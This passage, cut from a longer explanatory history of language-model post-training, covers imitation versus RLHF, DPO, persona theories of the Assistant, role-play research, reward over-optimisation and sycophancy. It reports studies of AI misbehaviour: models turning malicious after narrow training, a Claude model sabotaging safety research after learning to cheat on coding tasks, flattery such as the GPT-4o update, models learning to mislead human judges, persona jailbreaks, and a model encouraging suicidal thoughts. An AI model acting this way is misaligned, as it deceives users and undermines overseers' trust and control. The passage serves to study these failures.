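|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

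Format may explain part of both changes, as with InstructGPT's scores on DROP, because the test counts only exact matches with a short reference answer.

These results weaken LIMA's and URIAL's evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since their judges could have made the same mistake. But the results also support the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved their copies far more than extra conversations did, and they too concluded that ability comes mainly from pretraining.

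*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found a limit to that hypothesis. It compared versions of Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with versions fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The versions with task-specific training did far better on those tasks. So 1,000 suitable examples can improve more than the style of a model's answers. Imitation was enough to produce these gains, since the fine-tuning was all SFT. The result doesn't prove that the examples created an ability, because the base model might have solved the same problems given enough attempts.

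### Why Meta switched to comparisons

According to *Llama 2* (2023), many of the people who built the model's chat version also preferred at first to train it to imitate written demonstrations, which give a model more to learn from per example, and considered reinforcement learning unstable. They got better results when they replaced millions of demonstrations from other sources with a much smaller number of carefully written ones, and they stopped collecting them at 27,540.

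Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after checking 180 examples by hand and finding that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those people had written. More demonstrations of the same quality would have improved the model little, so Meta put more of its annotators' time into comparisons and collected over 1.4 million of them. It collected these in weekly batches, using answers from the latest versions of the model, to keep the reward model accurate.

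*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers attributed the success of RLHF to people and the model working together to produce the data. The survey notes that annotators vary less when they judge answers than when they write them, in addition to the familiar point that judging is easier.

Llama 2 doesn't prove that comparisons are better data than demonstrations, though they may well be. Meta collected about 50 times as many comparisons, so its experience, like OpenAI's, doesn't show what the same effort spent on better demonstrations would have achieved.

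### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Even if comparisons are the better data, a developer might not need reinforcement learning to use them. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons.

DPO starts from the ideal solution of the penalised objective, in which the new probability of an answer is its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

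$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In this direction, the equation starts with a trained model and gives the reward for which that model would be the ideal solution. Any language model therefore implies a reward that is higher for answers it has made more probable than the reference model did.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What is left of the implied reward is

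$$s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Using this as the score in the loss for training a reward model gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim C}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The developer trains only the language model $\pi$ and doesn't need a separate reward model. During training, $\pi$ computes the probabilities of answers that people have already compared, without generating any new ones.

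If a good answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.75, the combined probability of all the others falls from 0.98 to 0.25. With $\beta = 0.2$, the implied reward is $0.2 \log(0.75/0.02) \approx 0.73$ for the good answer and $0.2 \log(0.25/0.98) \approx -0.27$ for any of the others. The difference is about 1, so these probabilities would be optimal if the good answer's reward were 1 higher than that of the others.

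At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so every implied reward is zero and the loss on each pair is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model's implied rewards put the two in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summaries, using a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. SFT on the preferred summaries alone hardly improved the model. It learned much more from the contrast between preferred and rejected summaries than from imitating the preferred ones.

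DPO therefore drops reinforcement learning but still needs human judgments. For this reason, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) applies almost all of its analysis to DPO as well, though it still calls RLHF the dominant technique.

In later comparisons from 2024 by academic groups, a company and an open-source project, online methods consistently beat offline methods such as DPO (cited in Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025). Online methods keep generating new answers and scoring them with a reward model, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons between answers. DPO is still much simpler to implement and more stable to train, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

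### When judging is easier than producing

Online training's advantage is surprising, because the reward model learns only from the human comparisons and the language model's new answers contain no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues point out that going through a reward model can only lose information. They also prove that DPO and reinforcement learning lead to the same model if the optimisation is exact, the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, and the language model can represent the ideal solution.

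In practice, they found that online training did better than offline training. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, starting both versions from the same SFT model and using the same human comparisons, DPO loss and number of updates. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. An online round also improved a model that had already been through DPO, without new human data.

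Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap. The amount of data didn't seem to explain it, since nearly tripling the training data with summaries of further posts barely helped. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the penalty couldn't explain the whole gap either. But the reward model predicted the preferred summary in new pairs better than the rewards implied by DPO did, although both had learned from the same data.

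Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. In their example of a maze, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fairly few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are ideal for some simple rule. DPO has to learn the harder skill of producing good answers directly from the comparisons, and its search includes many models that are not ideal for any simple rule.

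This account holds only if judging answers is simpler than producing them, training can find simple rules from less data than complicated ones, and reinforcement learning comes close to the ideal solution for the rule it is given. It also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because these would determine how to produce good answers as well as how to judge them.

Three experiments test the explanation:

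- If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones were no better.
- With summaries of only two words, writing should be hardly more difficult than judging. The advantage of online training shrank to about 1 point at most.
- The researchers also replaced the judge with a version of ROUGE, the measure of overlap with a human reference. A judge of this kind has to know the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can simply copy it. Online training brought no gain here, though another pass of ordinary DPO brought a slight one, so there had been room to improve.

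The advantage disappeared in two of the results, and the ROUGE result is the more convincing because the other used two-word summaries, which may leave little for any method to improve. All of the experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, and they tested two ways of using comparisons rather than testing comparisons against demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it. They argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, from which a developer can also learn a reward, and to reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

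### What imitation can replace

Imitation can give a capable base model the manner of an assistant, but only if good answers already exist to imitate. Writing them is expensive, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the effort behind their 1,000 examples would be hard to scale up. Copying answers from a finished product is cheaper. Gudibande and colleagues point out that if two companies have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's chatbot without paying for its own human data. A competitive advantage based on RLHF may therefore be short-lived, while a better base model is harder to copy.

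Much of a chatbot's caution can be copied too. The imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic as they learned to decline requests in the same way. With eight examples in the URIAL prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 4.97 out of 5 for safety, compared with 5.00 for the version trained with RLHF. LIMA, which had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, was less dependable and responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues also say that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produces a weak answer, which a company with millions of users can't ignore.

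Imitation works less well when a demonstration contains a fact that the model never learned, because SFT still rewards the model for stating it. Gudibande and colleagues repeat Schulman's warning that this teaches a model to guess, so imitating a better-informed model may lead to more made-up answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and can penalise a confident guess, but only if the judge notices the mistake. The crowd workers who compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's often missed such mistakes.

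## 2021 to 2026: how models came to play an assistant and other roles on request

Chatbot users often get to know something like a character, which is polite, well read, keen to help and much the same from day to day. Developers call it the Assistant. Training on ChatGPT's answers can give another model a similar manner, but that doesn't explain where ChatGPT's manner came from, or why the same chatbot can play a pirate or a strict job interviewer on request.

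### Characters learned from text

The next words in a text depend on who is writing, so a network that predicts text well has to infer what kind of person wrote it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they will write.

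To write a story, a model has to represent several personas at once. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

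A base model can play a helpful assistant, as it can other characters. In 2021 Askell and colleagues produced a rough version of one by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in front of the user's message. Two of the researchers had written them without much planning. The assistant in these conversations never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. A likely reason is that helpful, polite people in ordinary text also tend to behave decently, so the model picked up traits that the examples didn't show.

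The researchers then removed the need for the prompt by training a copy of the model, without the conversations in its context, to give the same next-token probabilities as the original gave with them. This put the character into the model's parameters without any human ratings, so RLHF was not the only way to give a model a default character. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have limits, because it might only produce a blend of people in the training text, such as an assistant that sounds honest but implies it can book a flight when it can't.

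### An improviser, not an actor with a script

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) follows the pseudonymous writer janus in describing the language model as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. In this account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, although a character may behave as if it has them.

On this account, the model doesn't settle on one character at the start. Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A person who is asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user gives up and has it regenerate the final answer several times, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the character works in the same way. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation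 so far, and each new line rules some of them out. One can write this as

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid c, x)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the next reply and $c$ is a possible character. The reply's probability is an average over the characters, weighted by how well each one fits the conversation. The formula describes behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network stores anything like a list of characters.

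The account explains why a chatbot can depart from its intended role. The developer's description of the character is short, and a long conversation can outweigh it. Rejected lovers and rogue AI systems are common in fiction, so a chatbot may start playing one if a user steers the conversation that way, as Microsoft's Sydney did.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. They note that a model can commit to an object after all if it writes the object's name in a hidden monologue. Later reasoning models could do this.

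### What post-training added

Post-training made the Assistant the default character, so it appears without a long prompt. Post-training also let users get the model to play other characters with a simple instruction, such as a request to write a careless person's diary.

In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the difference. They told models to take on 15 personas, each with a high, neutral or low level of one of five personality traits. For extroversion, the personas were extroverted, introverted, and neither. The models answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts. GPT-4o then rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait, and a sentence counted as fitting the persona if its rating fell in the third of the scale that matched the persona's level. People who compared pairs of sentences mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings.

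| Model | Sentences that fit the persona (0 to 1) | Consistency within an answer (0 to 1) | Consistency between answers (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning only | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

A model that ignored the instruction would write the same kind of sentences for all three levels of a trait and score about 0.33 on average. The base models scored 0.41, so the instruction barely affected what they wrote. They also went off topic. In the interviews, only 61% of the base Llama's sentences revealed anything about the trait, compared with 95% for the tuned version. The scores in the table exclude the sentences that didn't.

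RLHF can't explain all of this improvement. Mistral 7B improved by 0.17 on the main measure without it, compared with 0.24 for Llama, and the two families differ in too many ways to attribute the remaining 0.07 to RLHF. The personas were given as instructions, so the test also penalised base models for not following instructions, as Shin and colleagues say. A base model might do much better if the prompt were the opening of an introvert's diary. The results therefore show that tuning made role-play available on request, but not that it taught the models what an introvert is like.

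Training can also help a model stay in character. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic deliberations and measured how accurately a classifier could identify which participant was speaking. Between the early and late parts of a simulation, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 when a prompt alone set the personas, and by 0.080 after fine-tuning. The change was smaller for the fine-tuned models in 12 of 18 comparisons.

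Larger models also play roles better. In *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026), models played ordinary people based on blog posts, in social scenes with other simulated characters. Three models judged the performances on eight measures, including emotional expression and coherence. The average score of Alibaba's Qwen3 models rose with each increase in size, from 3.09 out of 5 with 1.7 billion parameters to 3.81 with 32 billion. The largest may have had an advantage, since it was also one of the judges and played all the supporting characters.

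### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues turned the role-play account into a theory of post-training. They argue that a model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They name the idea and collect the evidence for it, but don't claim it as their own.

The theory predicts how training on one kind of task will affect behaviour elsewhere. Each training example raises the question of what sort of person would respond like that, and training makes the Assistant more like that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out treating the Assistant as one of three kinds of programmer, and then trains on examples in which the Assistant adds a security hole that nobody asked for:

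| Kind of programmer | Starting weight | Chance of adding the hole | Weight after one example | Weight after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 20% | under 0.01% |
| Careless | 9% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 20% | 75% |

Each new weight is the old weight times the chance of the behaviour, rescaled so that the three weights add up to 100%. A malicious programmer would behave badly in other settings too, so the damage should spread beyond programming.

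Marks and colleagues review experiments in which this happened. Models trained on insecure code began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Training another model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, reports that after Claude was trained to cheat on programming tasks, it sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

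The remedy was to ask for the cheating explicitly in the training prompts. When the prompts did this, the wider bad behaviour didn't appear. In the example with three programmers, all of them would probably write insecure code if a user asked for it, so writing it is no evidence of which one the Assistant is, and the weight given to each programmer doesn't change. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

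Other evidence comes from breaking a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. Marks and colleagues report that features found in a base model usually still work after post-training. In a version of GPT-4o that began behaving badly after narrow training, the feature with the strongest control over the bad behaviour also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. This suggests that the training had brought out a type of character the model had already learned.

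*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It uses a network's internal activity to choose which connections to remove, so that the rest behaves like a chosen persona. On a test of wealth-seeking, its best method scored 66.0% with a base version of Llama 2 13B and 70.5% with the instruction-tuned version, so tuning had evidently not erased the differences between personas.

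Some behaviour is also hard to explain as a deliberate result of post-training. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started a Claude model's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

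### Evidence that something new appears

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's preferences showed up even when its assistant character wasn't speaking, which shouldn't happen if post-training only refined that character. In the prompt, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The task is to work out a probability with dice if the coin lands heads, and to write a program to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result of the flip, and the model has to continue it.

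The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It still favoured the outcome leading to its preferred task when the researchers used other tasks or swapped which side of the coin led to which task. The base model usually gave each side about 50%. The Assistant wasn't speaking, so its preferences had somehow affected the model's predictions about the user's message.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may show up in everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like. They also suggest that the network itself may have acquired preferences, separate from any character. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text.

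Some internal features also appear only after post-training. In one study, these made up less than 1% of all features and often concerned refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Even this small share could matter a great deal if these features determine when the model refuses.

A model might also switch between characters for reasons that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the model misleads its users although no character is lying, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

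The theory is also hard to refute. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the model's limited skill at playing the part, much as an author can't write a character who knows more than the author does. That is reasonable, but it leaves few mistakes that could count against the theory. They are unsure how complete the theory is, and expect that much more post-training could make models less like characters, though they hadn't noticed this during 2025.

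The theory mostly supports the view that RLHF draws out abilities the model already has rather than creating new ones. If the theory is right, the Assistant's knowledge and social skill come largely from people in the pretraining text, and some of its faults might too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values nobody intended.

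### Locating the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters played by three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. For each role, they averaged the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, over the answers that were sufficiently in character. They also averaged it over answers in which the model behaved normally.

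The roles differed mainly along one direction. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activity and the average for the other roles.

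The researchers then pushed the models along this axis by adding to the models' internal activity as they wrote. When asked about its origins, Qwen normally named Alibaba, even if the prompt had told it to be an economist. After a push away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often made the models write in a mystical or theatrical style.

The axis seems to predate post-training. The researchers took it from tuned versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to push base models towards the Assistant. The base models then completed sentences beginning "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. The axis's association with being an AI seems to have come later. This supports the persona selection model, though not quite independently, since Jack Lindsey is an author of both works.

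The study also tested how consistently the models kept to the Assistant role. Other AI models played users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the role when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

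Models that drifted further from the Assistant were more likely to give harmful answers, though the role also mattered. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it for help with something harmful. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

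To hold the models in place, the researchers set a minimum for the position along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $h$ is the internal activity at one layer of the network, $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activity's current position on that axis, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed position. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 6, it adds nothing.

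They tested this on Qwen and Llama with prompts that assign a persona likely to agree to harmful requests. Without the limit, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. The limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit. They conclude that post-training steers models towards the Assistant but "only loosely tethers them to it".

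### Poor villains and unconvincing users

A model that stays more firmly in the Assistant role might be worse at playing other characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They asked leading chatbots to play each character in a given scene, and had a model deduct points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed good people and egoists, so making a character selfish lowered scores more than making a selfish character a villain.

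In one scene from a fantasy novel, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with threats and shoving, while GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a tense battle of wits. GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, although it ranked only tenth on a leaderboard of general chat quality. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help them play villains.

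Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the models' low scores on villains, and point to Claude's low ranking. This is plausible, but they didn't test any base models, and the two models that scored lowest on villains were Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which they don't single out as especially safety-trained. Scheming characters may be harder to write. Villains were also rare in the collection, at 2.6% of all portrayals, and if they are as rare in pretraining text, models have had fewer examples to learn from.

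Personality tests show a similar pull towards likeable characters. These are the shares of GPT-4o's sentences that fitted the persona in the study by Shin and colleagues:

| Level of the trait | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (for example, agreeable) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low (for example, disagreeable) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The model was worst at playing people with average traits, which a bias against wicked characters can't explain. When told to be neither open-minded nor closed-minded, it came across as open-minded. It stayed in character more easily in interviews than in social media posts because the interview questions named the trait. *PsyPlay* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that GPT-3.5 portrayed positive personalities more successfully than negative ones. Both groups suggest RLHF as a cause,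 since people who compare answers probably favour agreeable ones, but neither compared the same model before and after RLHF.

Developers often test a chatbot by having another one play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants were worse at playing users. Real users are vague, reveal what they want bit by bit and leave when they are done, while a chatbot playing a user tends to be clear and cooperative and rarely ends the conversation. The chatbots' opening messages were also less varied. On a measure of how few words two openings share, GPT-4o scored 74%, compared with 94% for real users.

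The researchers then trained models to play users, on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They got better results when they started from a base model than from one already tuned as an assistant, which is more direct evidence that assistant training makes at least one other role harder to learn. The choice of simulated user also affected test scores. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of programming and mathematics tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when a model trained for the role did. Post-training also reduces the variety of a model's answers in general.

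### Rewarding a good performance

If training a model for one character limits its ability to play others, developers can try to reward role-play directly. After DeepSeek-R1 showed how much a model could gain from checkable rewards, *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) proposed designing similar rewards for role-play. For instance, a model playing a historical figure should reason with the knowledge and prejudices of that person's time.

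No program can check whether a line suits a character. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model specifically for role-play, which was 13% better at ranking answers by preference than a standard Bradley-Terry model. *CPO* (2025) found that scores for single answers were unstable because they depended heavily on how the researchers worded the request to the judge, so it had the judge compare answers instead. RLHF uses comparisons for the same reason.

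Other papers split the problem into parts that are easier to judge. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards a model for working through ten aspects of the character before it responds, such as background knowledge and worldview, and uses a sample answer as a guide. *CRPO* (2026) gives separate rewards for doing the task and for speaking in the character's style.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for staying in character throughout a conversation. Three automatic measures checked whether the character's lines matched its description, its earlier lines and its answers to questions. Training on these rewards cut inconsistency by over 55% for models playing a patient, a student and a chat partner. The same measures were used for both training and testing, so a large improvement is less surprising, but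 the researchers had checked each measure against human judgments.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve role-play, and that automatic judges can supply much of the reward. They don't show how well the starting models could have played the same parts with a better prompt or several attempts.

### Character.AI

Role-play itself has also been a product. Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, cite a May 2025 report that it had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. They note that people use it for companionship and emotional support, particularly teenagers and older people who live alone.

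Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion at its peak. It has faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors.

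## 2022 to 2026: the limits of human approval and the move to checkable rewards

The reward in RLHF is an estimate of what people approve of. The estimate may be wrong, and people may approve of a bad answer. Both problems gave developers a reason to look for rewards that don't depend on approval, and by 2025 they had moved much of their training to tasks whose answers a program can check.

### A rising score and falling quality

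OpenAI's summarisation team found in 2020 that training too hard for reward made summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they trained a language model to score well on a smaller reward model, and used the gold model to score its answers at points during training.

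The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's starting point. The constant $a$ reflects how much quality improves at first, and $b$ how quickly over-optimisation eats into the improvement. The peak comes where $\log d = a/b - 1$. As an illustration, take invented constants of $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, and a learned score that rises by 0.6 for each unit of $d$:

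| KL divergence from the start | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 144 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| 400 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

A developer who watched only the learned score would see steady progress down the table, even though almost all of the actual improvement has gone by the last row.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning, when a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. For the test question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single questions are noisier than the averages, and the gold score for this one recovered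 later.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, including random error in the reward model. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average. This kind of well-behaved noise slows the gain but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any the reward model has learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping.

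Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed barely better than chance. The KL penalty made training stop earlier on the curve but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model partway through, as Meta did every week for Llama 2. If the constants stayed the same each time, four rounds that each covered a distance of 3 would give a total gain of 4.56 in the example above, against 1.24 for a single run to a distance of 12. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their formula but didn't test it.

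DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation.

More human data helps less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

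$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, though a large reward model again took the place of people. It also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop training early.

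### Flattery

These experiments assume that the labels are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied a case where they may not be. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in all of them. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants praised a poem more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

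To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

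Training can magnify a preference of that size. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24 points. That lead multiplies the odds of the flattering answer in the ideal solution of the RLHF objective by about 3 when $\beta$ is 0.2, and by more than 100 when $\beta$ is 0.05. In practice, the reward also depends on everything else the reward model has learned. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some kinds of flattery increased and others decreased. They got more truthful answers by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversation that the preference model scored.

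*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found a modest preference for answers that validated the user, weaker than the usual account suggests. Ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as it may be when the user is right or grieving.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

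The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because it also measured approval, so a model that had learned to seek approval would do well in it.

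OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over personality problems, even when user trials look good. These tests can stop a bad release, but they don't remove the training data's incentive to flatter.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Flattery is fairly easy to spot when someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for judging correctly.

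| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
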